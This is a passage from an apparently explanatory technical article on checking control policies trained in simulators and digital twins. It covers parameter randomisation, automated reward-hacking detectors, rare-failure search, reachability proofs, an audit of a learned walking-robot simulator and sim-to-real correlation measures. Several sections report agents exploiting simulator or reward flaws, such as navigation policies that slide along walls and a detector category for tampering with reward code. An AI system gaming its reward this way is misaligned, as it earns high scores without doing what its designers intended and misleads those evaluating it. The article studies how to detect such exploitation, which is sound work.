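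Varying the twin's parameters during training can prevent exploits that depend on a precise value, much as randomness in the learned Doom simulator made it harder for the agent to make fireballs vanish. The policy usually loses some performance as a result. A robot trained to walk on both ice and rubber will walk more cautiously on an ordinary floor than one trained for that floor.

Suppose a robot trained with friction between 0.4 and 0.8 succeeds in all 10,000 fresh versions of the simulator. An engineer can then be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 0.03% of the versions in that range. If the real floor is wet and its friction is 0.3, the 10,000 successes are no evidence about how the robot will perform there, because none of them involved such a floor. Extending the range down to 0.2 would cover this case, but someone would have to anticipate it.

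An error in the simulator's structure is harder to deal with, because engineers can randomise only the quantities they have made adjustable. If motors respond instantly in all 10,000 versions, no choice of friction or mass will produce a slow motor. Likewise, randomising the efficiency of the hotel's heat pump would give thousands of versions that all reward the half-hour burst.

### Removing a suspect feature and retraining

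When a test points to a particular feature, such as contact with a wall or heating at full power, engineers can remove it or forbid its use, train new policies, and see how much of the advantage remains. They need to retrain because a policy that has learned to push off a wall will fail when the wall is removed, even if another policy could do just as well without it. Because training results vary by chance, engineers need several training runs with the feature and several without.

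Brenner and colleagues did something similar when they penalised floating solar panels. The best score fell after this and later patches, which suggests how much of it had depended on flaws.

A loss of advantage shows that the policy relied on the feature, but the feature may still be real. The fusion controller that used the wrong magnetic coils would probably have done worse without them, yet the coils worked on the real machine. To find out whether a feature is real, engineers need a small experiment on that feature alone. At the hotel, metering the electricity used in one half-hour burst would show whether it was 25 kWh or 29. The retraining test also requires engineers to suspect a particular feature first, and the retrained policy may be exploiting a different flaw.

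### Automated detectors of reward hacking

These tests take work, and a team may train hundreds of policies. Shihab, Akter and Sharma built software to flag suspicious runs automatically, described in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025). Reward hacking means collecting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, so it includes exploiting flaws in either the reward or the simulator. They collected 15,247 training episodes using five learning algorithms in 15 environments, mostly video games, simulated robots and grid mazes.

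The study used six detectors to detect exploitation. One compares the reward with a separate score for the true goal, and another checks whether the correlation between the two is falling. The other four check for odd statistical patterns in the reward, unusual sequences of actions, scores far outside the normal range, and interference with the code that calculates the reward.

The combined system flagged 81.7% of the hacking episodes (its recall), and 78.4% of the episodes it flagged were hacking (its precision). Both figures come from only the 2,156 episodes that three experts labelled. The experts agreed well, scoring 0.847 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Labelling the other 13,091 episodes would have cost too much, so the researchers counted them as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged them. They acknowledge that this is circular and do not use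 those episodes to measure accuracy.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common hacking is. Hacking occurred in 21.3% of the expert-labelled episodes, partly because three of the environments were designed to provoke it. If it occurred in only 2% of a team's episodes and the detectors were otherwise just as accurate, nearly four in five alarms would be false.

The 2026 paper by Akter and colleagues is the latest version of this study, with a new title and a new emphasis on language models. Its abstract attributes the same two figures to a stress test that changes features an agent might exploit, including physics parameters. But its appendices attribute them to the original six detectors, none of which changes the physics. The figures are therefore not evidence that varying the physics detects exploits with that accuracy.

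The later version adds a useful error analysis. Of 50 hacking episodes that the detectors missed, 38% were too subtle to cross a threshold and 26% involved new kinds of exploit, such as bugs specific to one environment. Of 50 false alarms, 42% were legitimate new strategies. In one, a simulated animal tried running backwards, which eventually led to a gait that used 12% less energy. The detector for out-of-range scores, the one most relevant to simulator bugs, became 22% less accurate when the researchers moved it to a different kind of environment, because each physics engine has its own bugs.

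The detectors have a more basic limitation in a digital twin because two of them need a trustworthy score for the true goal, and the simulator calculates that score too. The hotel's candidate is rewarded for using less electricity, which is what the hotel wants, so the reward and the true goal agree even though the twin gets the amount of electricity wrong. A 7% saving is also not far outside the normal range. Only the detector for unusual sequences of actions could flag the burst.

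### Searching for rare failures

A policy that exploits no flaws in the twin may still be dangerous in rare conditions, and ordinary rollouts are an inefficient way to find out. To be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, an engineer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

A directed search needs far fewer runs. The engineer defines a safety margin, such as the smallest distance between a robot arm and a person during a run, and uses an optimiser to search for starting states and disturbances that reduce it. If the margin falls below zero, the run is a failure, and the engineer can replay it to see what went wrong.

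Engineers can estimate how often failures happen by making rare events common in the simulation and then correcting for the change, which is called importance sampling. Suppose a cooling plant overheats only when a heatwave, a sensor fault and a chiller breakdown coincide, and each independently has a 1% chance of happening in a given run. Ordinary sampling would produce about one such run in a million. If the engineer raises each chance to 50%, one run in eight contains all three. Each of these failures is then given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 0.000008, and multiplying that weight by one eighth gives the correct rate of one in a million.

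The correction is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. In a real heatwave, chillers work harder and break down more often, so heatwaves and breakdowns aren't independent and the true rate could be far higher. An optimiser that looks for failures can also exploit the simulator, just as a policy can, and report a collision that could never happen. That mistake usually does little harm, because an engineer can examine the run and discard it. Failures that can happen in the real system but not in the twin are more serious, because no amount of searching in the twin will find them.

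### Proving that the policy stays safe in the model

Even if a search finds no failure, one may still exist. Reachability analysis can rule that out by calculating a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then another set for two steps, and so on. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, no run of the model can reach one within the period covered.

Suppose a room's temperature starts within 1 °C of its target and must stay within 1 °C. At each step, the policy halves the deviation, and draughts can change the temperature by up to 0.3 °C. The deviation is therefore at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.8 °C after one step and 0.7 °C after two, and this bound keeps shrinking towards 0.6 °C. This short calculation shows that the temperature stays within 1 °C of the target at every step, in all of the infinitely many possible runs.

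With a neural network and nonlinear equations, the exact sets are too complicated to calculate, so the software encloses them in simpler, slightly larger shapes. The excess can build up quickly. If a crude tool treated the room's deviation and the policy's correction as independent, it would have to allow for a correction in the wrong direction. Its limits would be 1.8 °C after one step, 3.0 °C after two and 4.8 °C after three, and it would fail to prove that the room is safe, although it is. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early methods for neural networks often had large errors of this kind.

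In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) present CLIPPER, a tool that can track such connections from one step to the next. When a set is too large for the tool to reach an answer, it divides the set and analyses each part separately. The researchers tried CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, where a system under neural-network control had to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. The required property was false in four of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it true in six of the other eight.

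The largest systems CLIPPER verified had six state variables. One was a cruise control, which took half a second to verify over 50 steps, and the other was a controller for the orientation of a rotating body, which took 3.5 seconds over 30 steps. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five other tools in the comparison could verify a quadrotor drone with 12 variables. They also all failed on a docking spacecraft with only four, so the number of variables isn't the only difficulty.

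*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a serious problem in reachability analysis, the "curse of dimensionality". If a tool divided the range of each variable into ten parts, six variables would give a million combinations and 12 would give a trillion. The cooling plants in the opening section had 50 variables. FABRIC tries to reduce the burden by combining the usual forward calculation with one that works backwards.

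A successful proof applies only to the equations that went into it. Akinwande and colleagues followed the competition's guidelines and approximated each system's continuous motion with Euler's method, which adds energy to a simulated frictionless spring. Their proofs therefore cover a step-by-step approximation of a model of the system, but not what happens between steps. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would move 2 metres between steps.

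A proof that is correct for the model can fail to hold in the real room if the model omits something. Suppose the real heating valve takes one step to respond, a delay the model leaves out. If the room starts 1 °C too cold, a draught can cool it by another 0.3 °C before the correction arrives, leaving it 1.3 °C too cold.

Reachability analysis can allow for some model error by treating it as a disturbance. If engineers knew that the real temperature was always within 0.3 °C of the model's prediction at the end of each step, even with draughts and valve delays, the proof would hold for the real room at each step. In this example, the delay alone causes an error of 0.5 °C on the first step. Raising the allowance to 0.8 °C to cover both would raise the limit after one step to 1.3 °C, and the proof would fail.

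## Controlled experiments: training in one simulator and testing in another

Testing a policy on the real system can be expensive or dangerous, so researchers often use a second simulator instead. They train the policy in one simulator, run it unchanged in the other and compare the results.

In these experiments, the test simulator stands in for the real plant. Researchers can start it from any state, read every variable and let hundreds of bad policies crash at little cost. They can also build many versions of the training simulator, each with a different fault, and see which faults lead to bad policies. On a real plant, the policy from each version would need its own trial.

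The experiment can't test the effects of anything that both simulators leave out. If neither includes the steam from the shower, for example, no policy will fail in the experiment because of steam. The two simulators may also differ from each other much less or much more than either differs from the real system. A check that succeeds in the experiment may therefore still fail on a real plant, so these experiments are best at exposing weak checks. If a check can't pick out the good simulators when the truth is known, there is little reason to trust it on a real plant.

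### An audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (November 2026), the independent researcher Joyjeet Singh examines a published simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The simulator comes from *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), which also reports running policies trained in this kind of simulator on real robots. The simulator is a neural network that, 50 times per simulated second, predicts the robot's next state from the last 32 states and joint commands. A state consists of 45 numbers, such as the body's speed and the angle of each joint. Each prediction becomes an input to the next, and policy training uses rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

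The audit covers one robot with one trotting gait on flat ground. Singh used no robot hardware and worked mostly on a 2017 laptop, starting from the code, one trained simulator and 200 seconds of walking data that Li and colleagues had released. The walking data had itself been recorded in a physics simulator. Singh rebuilt the network, confirmed that it matched the released code exactly, and then trained and measured several hundred simulators. Singh set the rules for judging many of the tests before running them. Nobody else has reproduced the findings yet.

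### How the error grows with the horizon

Singh compared two ways of training the simulator. In teacher forcing, the network predicts every step from the recorded previous state. In rollout training, it predicts eight steps in a row, each from its own previous prediction. The table compares the two methods' errors on recordings not used in training. The last column covers a separate test in which Singh removed the smallest 30% of a simulator's weights, a common way to shrink a network.

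| Horizon | Error of teacher forcing, relative to rollout training | Skill kept after removing 30% of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.02 s) | 0.90 | 90% |
| 24 steps (0.5 s) | 1.5 | 83% |
| 100 steps (2 s) | 2.0 | 39% |
| 368 steps (7.4 s) | 5.0 | −41% |

Teacher forcing gave a smaller error than rollout training one step ahead, but at 368 steps its error was five times that of rollout training, which did better on all ten held-out episodes. After two seconds, in which the robot walked 1.5 m, the teacher-forced simulator's predicted position was off by 0.84 m and the rollout-trained simulator's by 0.51 m. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity was more accurate than either simulator, with an error of 0.45 m.

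During training, a teacher-forced network never receives its own mistaken predictions as input. To measure the effect of this, Singh started two copies of a simulator from almost identical states, gave them the same commands and tracked the difference between them. In simulators trained one step ahead, the difference grew at 0.61 per second, which multiplies it by 3.4 in two seconds. In those trained on eight-step rollouts, it shrank by more than half over the same time. The released simulator, which learned from about 750 times as much data as Singh's, is an exception because its errors are low even though differences grow at 0.70 per second. A high growth rate is therefore a reason to examine a simulator more closely, but not a sufficient reason to reject it.

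The skill in the last column is the simulator's advantage over a forecast that nothing changes. The smaller simulator kept 90% of that advantage one step ahead, so it would probably have passed a one-step test. It kept 39% at the two-second horizon used for policy training, and by 368 steps it was worse than the forecast of no change. Brief further training restored the lost skill. But such results don't carry over from one simulator to another. Rounding the weights to 8 bits barely harmed the rebuilt simulators, but it tripled the released simulator's error at 100 steps.

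### Disagreement and alarms

The released simulator is an ensemble of five output networks that share most of their parameters. At 100 steps, their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities grow along any rollout, but a weaker correlation of 0.42 remained when Singh held the rollout and the step fixed.

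The disagreement greatly underestimated the size of the error. If it were a correct standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. Covering 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps. The weight λ in the uncertainty penalty described in the previous section can correct for a constant factor, but not for one that grows almost fivefold during a rollout.

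Singh also looked for an alarm that could warn, during a rollout, that the predictions had become worse than a forecast of no change. One candidate checked whether the predicted joint angles changed as the predicted joint speeds implied. Given one bad step and one good step, it rated the bad one as more suspicious 54% of the time (95% interval 40 to 68%), where guessing would be right 50% of the time. This check fails because the angles and speeds in a wrong prediction can still agree with each other. An alarm based on the growth of small differences scored 50%, and counting the steps since the start scored 64%.

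### Policies that scored well and fell

To test policies, Singh built a physics model of the robot in MuJoCo from the manufacturer's description and adjusted it to match the recording. Li and colleagues' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes there, so a good policy could walk in the model. Singh then trained new policies entirely inside learned simulators and ran each for 80 episodes in the physics model.

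A policy trained in the released simulator had a return of 2.07 there and fell in 10% of its test episodes. Policies trained in three rebuilt simulators had returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, and fell in every test episode. Choosing the policy with the highest training return would have meant choosing one that could not walk. The returns are not quite comparable, because each rebuilt simulator was a single network, with no disagreement between networks to penalise. This may account for some of the higher returns, but it doesn't explain the falls.

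One cause was that none of the recording's 10,000 rows contains a fall, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling to learn from. At most 0.2% of runs inside them ended in a fall. Even when Singh gave them the true states leading up to a fall, the simulators predicted a fall due within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. A policy could therefore keep collecting reward while moving in ways that would topple a real robot.

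But this can't be the whole explanation, since the released simulator also missed all eight such falls by the policy trained in it. Another difference is that the failed policies strayed far from the training data, as the previous section mentioned, while the one from the released simulator strayed only 1.9 times as far as Li and colleagues' policy did. In addition, only 12.8% of the speeds and turning rates commanded in training were close to a recorded one.

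Singh tried two remedies. The first rebuilt the simulator as an ensemble so that the penalty for disagreement would apply. One policy trained in it stood still, and another fell in every episode. For the second, Singh generated 6 million transitions in the physics model, including heavy noise and random motion, and trained new simulators on them. In one of these, the average run shrank from 228 steps to 1 because the penalty at each step outweighed the reward for walking, and the policy learned to stop almost immediately. Singh later found two mistakes that partly explain this failure. The training gave too little weight to some variables, such as the body's tilt, and covered only about a tenth of the data. The failure is therefore weak evidence against training on broader data.

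### A score that rewarded standing still

Singh next compressed the released simulator in eight ways and trained two policies in each of the nine versions, including the original. Singh planned to measure success by the return from training, recalculated in the physics model. Results from three versions show what went wrong with this measure.

| Simulator | Return in the physics model | Episodes with a fall | Walking score of each policy |
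|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 16.8 | 37% | 0.61, 0.57 |
| 10% of weights removed | 9.4 | 38% | 0.25, 0.53 |
| 50% of weights removed | 9.9 | 0% | 0.07, 0.07 |

The version with half its weights removed ranked third of the nine by return. Its policies never walked and so never fell, and they received enough reward for staying upright to rank above policies that walked but sometimes fell.

Singh then introduced a walking score, which gives each step the value

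exp(−(‖v − c‖² + (ω − c_ω)²) / 0.25)

where v and ω are the robot's velocity and turning rate, and c and c_ω are the ones requested. Every step after a fall counts as zero. A robot that walks 0.1 m/s too slowly scores 0.96, and one that stands still when asked to walk at 1 m/s scores 0.02. Over the whole set of commands, standing still averages 0.069 and Li and colleagues' policy averages 0.942.

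By this score, only the released simulator and its two most lightly compressed copies produced policies that walked. These three also had the lowest prediction errors, so accuracy did separate good simulators from badly damaged ones.

### More accurate simulators, worse policies

The result was different for small changes. Singh gave the released simulator a little extra training on data from the physics model, where the policies would later be tested, and saved copies along the way. Singh then trained two or three policies in each of 18 copies and counted a copy as failed if most of its policies had a walking score below 0.15.

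All 18 copies predicted the physics model more accurately than the released simulator did, at both one step and eight steps, but 13 of them failed to produce walking policies. At the original learning rate, 20 training updates were enough to cause this failure, and at a tenth of that rate, 160 were enough. The three copies with the lowest one-step error all failed, as did the three with the lowest eight-step error.

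Measuring accuracy over longer horizons was more informative, but the results were still mixed. At 100 steps, only two of the 18 copies were more accurate than the released simulator. Across all 19 simulators, though, the rank correlation between accuracy at 100 steps and the walking score was only 0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.65. The three simulators with the lowest error at 368 steps all worked.

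Singh deliberately placed the tests near the point where policies stopped walking, so 13 out of 18 is not a general failure rate. The main comparisons between checks, which Singh had named in advance, were inconclusive. No one knows why the extra training did harm. It may have increased the disagreement between the five output networks, which would raise the penalty for walking, but this has not been tested.

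### Running a known good policy inside the simulator

One inexpensive check did much better than prediction error at ranking the 19 simulators. It reverses the usual order by taking a policy that already works and asking whether it still works in the simulator:

1. Choose a policy with a good record on the real system, or on whatever stands in for it.
2. Run that policy inside the learned simulator, with the same commands.
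3. Compare how often it falls and how closely it follows the commands with its record outside.
4. For an ensemble, also measure the disagreement during these runs.

Singh used Li and colleagues' policy as the trusted policy. How well it followed commands inside a simulator had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the walking scores of policies later trained there. The rank correlation was 0.84 for low disagreement and about −0.4 for prediction accuracy at eight steps, so simulators that were more accurate at eight steps tended to produce worse policies. Running the trusted policy also revealed a fault that did not show up in the prediction errors. One of the simulators trained on 6 million transitions predicted the physics model better than the released simulator did at 1, 8 and 100 steps, but the trusted policy fell in 39% of its runs there and in none of its runs in the released simulator.

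This remains secondary evidence, and Singh had registered it as such. All 19 simulators are versions of the released one, so the check may only measure how far the extra training had moved each copy from the original. Comparing the check with a measure that ranked the simulators partly backwards also makes it look better than it is. It needs to be tested on simulators that don't derive from the released one.

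The check also requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first robot may not have. A plant already in operation can use its incumbent policy, but a twin fitted to that policy's records may pass too easily. For example, both faulty twins of the cooling plant in the recorded-data section would pass, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

### Heating, fusion and convection

Researchers have found a similar split in energy systems. In *Very Exciting*, Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026) trained 12 neural networks to predict indoor temperature, using data from 64 simulated houses, and then used the networks to control heating in 32 other simulated houses for a month. They used a planner instead of a trained policy. Every 15 minutes, it searched for the heating schedule with the lowest predicted cost over the next 12 hours and carried out the first step. Such a planner can exploit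 a model's errors just as a learning agent can.

The researchers trained some networks on data from ordinary thermostat operation and others on data from houses where they had deliberately varied the heating. The table shows four of the 12 networks, with their average error when predicting one hour ahead and a penalty that combines discomfort and heating.

| Network | Training data | Error in ordinary operation | Error while controlling | Cost |
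|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.03 °C | 1.31 °C | 15,703 |
| Simple network | Ordinary | 0.07 °C | 3.56 °C | 81,198 |
| Transformer | Varied heating | 0.14 °C | 0.14 °C | 637 |
| Simple network | Varied heating | 0.27 °C | 0.26 °C | 607 |

The two networks that predicted ordinary operation best were by far the worst at control. A conventional controller with no model had a cost of 964. Thermostats keep a house near its target temperature, so their records contain little about what happens when the heating stays off for hours, but the planner could choose to leave it off that long. The simple network trained on ordinary data heated the houses least of all 12, and nearly all of its cost was discomfort. Error during control was a much better guide to cost, although it did not rank the last two rows correctly.

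The houses came from the same simulator in training and testing, and the planner had perfect weather forecasts. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the training data, but it may understate the difficulties in a real house.

Shi, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Forecasting to Feedback*, ran a closer equivalent of the robot audit for EXL-50U, a tokamak in China. They trained four learned simulators on data from a physics program that models the plasma, and trained a policy in each simulator. They then tested each policy, unchanged, in the physics program six times, for 0.4 seconds per test. The simulator with the largest prediction error produced the worst policy, which completed four tests. The other three policies each completed five. In the one test each failed, the policy from the most accurate simulator lasted 43% of the test, while the policy from a simulator with nearly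 twice the error lasted 94%. That difference comes from one run per policy, so it is much weaker evidence than the heating costs.

In the tokamak study, policies did worse when Shi and colleagues trained them with random disturbances added to their actions, a common precaution that is often thought to make policies more robust. These policies completed 5 of 24 tests, while those trained without disturbances completed 19. The researchers tested only one level of disturbance, and a milder one might have done better.

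Plotzki and Peitz (2026), in *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Bénard convection*, show that improving a policy can take it outside the simulator's training data. The best policies reduced convection in a fluid heated from below by merging four circulating cells into two. Data from random actions contained very few examples of the two-cell state, and a simulator trained on them could not predict it. Policies trained in that simulator reduced heat transport from 4.00 to 3.31, on a scale where 1 means no convection. When the researchers kept adding data from the policy as it improved, heat transport fell to 2.97, compared with 2.74 for training directly in the physics program. Starting training in this second simulator and finishing in the physics program gave 2.75 and cut the training time from over four hours to under two and a half.

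Like the audit, these studies indicate that a simulator's accuracy on data from one controller is a poor guide to its accuracy under another that optimises against it. The heating and convection results also suggest a remedy, which is to collect data in the states the new controller will reach. The audit's failure with 6 million transitions does not contradict this, because that training contained mistakes.

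### Models trained for the decision

*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a small example of how the best predictor can lead to the wrong decision. An action a changes the state by a − a³, and a higher state is better. An engineer fits a straight line to data with actions between −1.5 and 1.5. The large actions dominate the fit, so the line has a slope of about −0.35. It predicts that an action of 0.58 lowers the state by 0.20, but the action raises it by 0.38. A line with an upward slope would fit the data worse overall but would rank the policies correctly.

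Amad and van der Schaar train twins to rank candidate policies correctly as well as to make predictions. They take the target ranking from estimates based on recorded data. Across six simulated control tasks that stood in for real systems, this training reduced the average loss from choosing the wrong policy by 54%, but increased one-step prediction error by 17%.

Mayfrank, Dernek and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for eNMPC*, tried a related idea on a simulated plant that extracts nitrogen from air. A controller that planned with a model fitted only for prediction went slightly outside its operating limits in 16.3% of time steps. After the researchers adjusted the model to improve the controller's results, the controller stayed within the limits throughout a three-day test. The adjustment and the test used the same plant simulator, so the test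 cannot detect whether the model adapted to that simulator's errors, which the researchers acknowledge may have happened.

Simulators that predict better sometimes produce better policies. In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), learned simulators of the video games Amidar and Qbert that had lower error on held-out data also produced significantly better policies. The same was true of the compressed copies of the robot simulator.

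An inaccurate simulator can also be good enough to compare existing policies. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, trained 45 policies for each of two simulated walking and running tasks, then scored them in a learned simulator. The rank correlations with the true returns were 0.96 and 0.80, partly because errors that affected all the policies alike cancelled out. The researchers then trained ten of the policies for each task a little further against the learned simulator. This lowered the policies' true returns by an average of 22 points on one task and 28 on the other, where the original policies' returns had ranged from 40 to 116 and from 24 to 171, respectively.

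## Paired trials: the same policy in simulation and on the real machine

Ariq and Ahmad could check a learned simulator's ranking of 45 policies because a second simulator supplied the true returns. A real machine can also supply them, but slowly. In a paired trial, engineers run the same policy in the simulator and on the machine, from the same starting position and with the same objects in the same places, and compare the results. This pairing lets them learn more from each real run.

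Robots suit this method because, unlike the heated house in Madrid, they can return to a starting position within minutes.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that engineers measure how often four policies succeed on a real robot and in two simulators, X and Y.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 95% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| C | 55% | 75% | 60% |
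| D | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| *Pearson correlation* | | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| *Spearman rank correlation* | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| *Mean maximum rank violation* | | 0.025 | 0.15 |
| *Mean bias* | | +14 points | +4 points |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated scores x and the real scores y follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The measure helps decide whether a simulated improvement is worth pursuing. For simulator X, the best-fitting line rises by 1.24 real points per simulated point, so a policy that gains 10 points in X should gain about 12 on the robot.

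The Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. It is suited to choosing a shortlist for real trials, where only the order matters. X and Y both score 0.80 because each ranks one pair of neighbouring policies in the wrong order.

Those two mistakes would not cost the same. X swaps B and C, which are 5 points apart on the robot, while Y swaps A and B, which are 30 points apart. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) to capture this difference:

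MMRV = (1/K) Σᵢ maxⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| · [the simulator orders i and j wrongly]

K is the number of policies, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all K policies. The result helps an engineer decide whether to deploy the policy that scores best in simulation without comparing it with the others on the robot. An engineer who relied on Y would deploy B and lose 30 points.

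None of these three measures changes if every simulated score rises by 10 points. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot in a learned simulator, therefore also reports the mean bias, the average of simulated minus real success. Bias matters when a policy has to meet a fixed standard. If the requirement were 65% success, B and C would pass in X but fail on the robot. So although X is much better than the other simulator for ranking these policies, it is worse for certifying them.

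### The robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) found a case of simulator exploitation in an early set of paired trials, reported in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. They tested Habitat, a simulator of building interiors that had been used for a navigation competition in 2019. The robot had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 cm of it. The team scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, loaded the scans into Habitat, and ran nine policies over the same routes in the room and the simulator. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the same number of simulated runs took under a minute.

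With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18. All except one of the policies succeeded almost every time in Habitat, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. For a second score, which also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.603.

Part of the cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. The program also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line cut through the wall, so it recorded some routes as shorter than the shortest possible route. Policies had learned to use this. The real robot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact.

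Kadian and colleagues then tested the same nine policies in 22 versions of the simulator, combining sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Turning off both sliding and random error gave the best agreement, raising the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the route score. Of the 36 policy pairs, the number ranked in the wrong order by route score fell from nine to five.

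The corrected figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the best of 22 settings using the same real runs that produced the correlation (the selection effect again). The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only nine policies. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.97 for the estimate of 0.844.

Three of the policies had trained with sliding on and six with it off. In scans of other buildings, switching sliding off cut the average route score from 0.61 to 0.34 for the first group and from 0.63 to 0.46 for the second, which suggests that the first group may have come to depend on it. But on the real robot, the first group averaged 0.61 and the second 0.55. The exploit made Habitat's scores misleading, but the policies trained with it did no worse than the others in that room.

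### Three simulators and five robot policies

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compares three simulators using the same policies. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The researchers ran five of these models on up to nine tabletop tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, totaling 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. To vary the conditions, they altered the lighting or image quality, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, or substituted an object the policy had not seen.

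They also measured how much each kind of change hurt each policy:

sensitivity = (best success rate − success rate under this change) / (best success rate − worst success rate)

For each policy, the least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The table gives the average scores over the five policies, next to each simulator's average rank correlation with the real robot.

| | Rank correlation | Image | Layout | Instruction | New object |
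|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.700 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.400 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |

REALM ranked the policies most accurately and also came closest to the real pattern of weaknesses. A team that relied on VLA-Arena would have worked on moved objects, although unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem on the real robot. The researchers conclude that a good simulator should make policies fail as they do in reality. That is sensible advice for anyone who uses a simulator to decide what to fix, but three simulators are too few to establish that accurate rankings and realistic failures generally go together.

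The rank correlations are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. With five policies, a random order would have a correlation of 0.7 or more with the real ranking 12% of the time on any one type of change. The real ranking is also uncertain, because each policy had only five real runs per task and type of change. Over nine tasks, the standard error of each policy's success rate is up to 7 percentage points.

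The averages can also mislead someone who only wants to find the best policy. On the real robot, the policy π0.5 came first under three of the four types of change. It came first under all four in both REALM and VLA-Arena, so each matched the real winner in three of the four cases. REALM was better only at ranking the other policies.

To make the test fairer, the researchers then gave the policies a little extra training on demonstrations recorded in REALM, so that unfamiliar graphics or camera angles would not hurt their performance there. Some policies got worse at some tasks, but the average rank correlation rose from 0.700 to 0.875, and the MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. When the researchers compared 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations per task, 10 gave the best agreement overall. With 20, the pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies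 had memorised the tasks and no longer responded much to the wording of the instruction.

### High correlations from few policies

Papers on several newer simulators report much higher correlations. Some of these simulators are learned from video of robots, and others are physics simulators with scenes that software reconstructs from images of a real place. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares a learned simulator with RoboArena, a public ranking based on trials with real robots. *DREAM* (2026) and *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) test reconstructed scenes.

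| Simulator | Type | Policies | Agreement with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Learned | 8 | Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970 |
| *DREAM* | Reconstructed | 3 | Pearson 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, MMRV 0 |
| *WorldComposer* | Reconstructed | 4, at four levels of difficulty | Pearson 0.91 |

RoboWorld's result is strong even with only eight policies, since the approximate 95% interval for its Pearson correlation is 0.94 to 0.998. DREAM's perfect ranking is much weaker evidence, because a random order of three policies is right one time in six. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also relies on three policies, with five real runs of each policy per task.

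The figure for WorldComposer comes from 16 points, one for each policy at each level of difficulty. If all 16 were independent, the interval would be 0.75 to 0.97. But they come from only four policies, and four independent points would give an interval from −0.41 to almost 1. The correct interval is wider than the first and narrower than the second.

Pooling results across tasks can also produce a high correlation when the simulator ranks the policies wrongly on every task. Suppose policies A and B succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task on the real machine, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator gives them 80% and 90% on the easy task, and 10% and 20% on the hard one. It ranks the worse policy first on both tasks, yet the Pearson correlation over the four points is 0.96, because both policies score much lower on the hard task in simulation, as they do on the real machine. *H2RBench*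 (2026), which pools 16 combinations of method and task, guards against this by also calculating the MMRV within each task.

The correlation is also higher when the policies span a wide range of success rates. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.88 for a learned simulator, using policies chosen to span such a range. That is a reasonable test of whether a simulator can be used to distinguish strong policies from weak ones. But an engineer choosing between an incumbent that succeeds 88% of the time and a candidate that succeeds 91% of the time needs a much finer distinction, and a high correlation over a wide range doesn't guarantee that the simulator is accurate enough for that.

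### Optimistic simulators and the wrong failures

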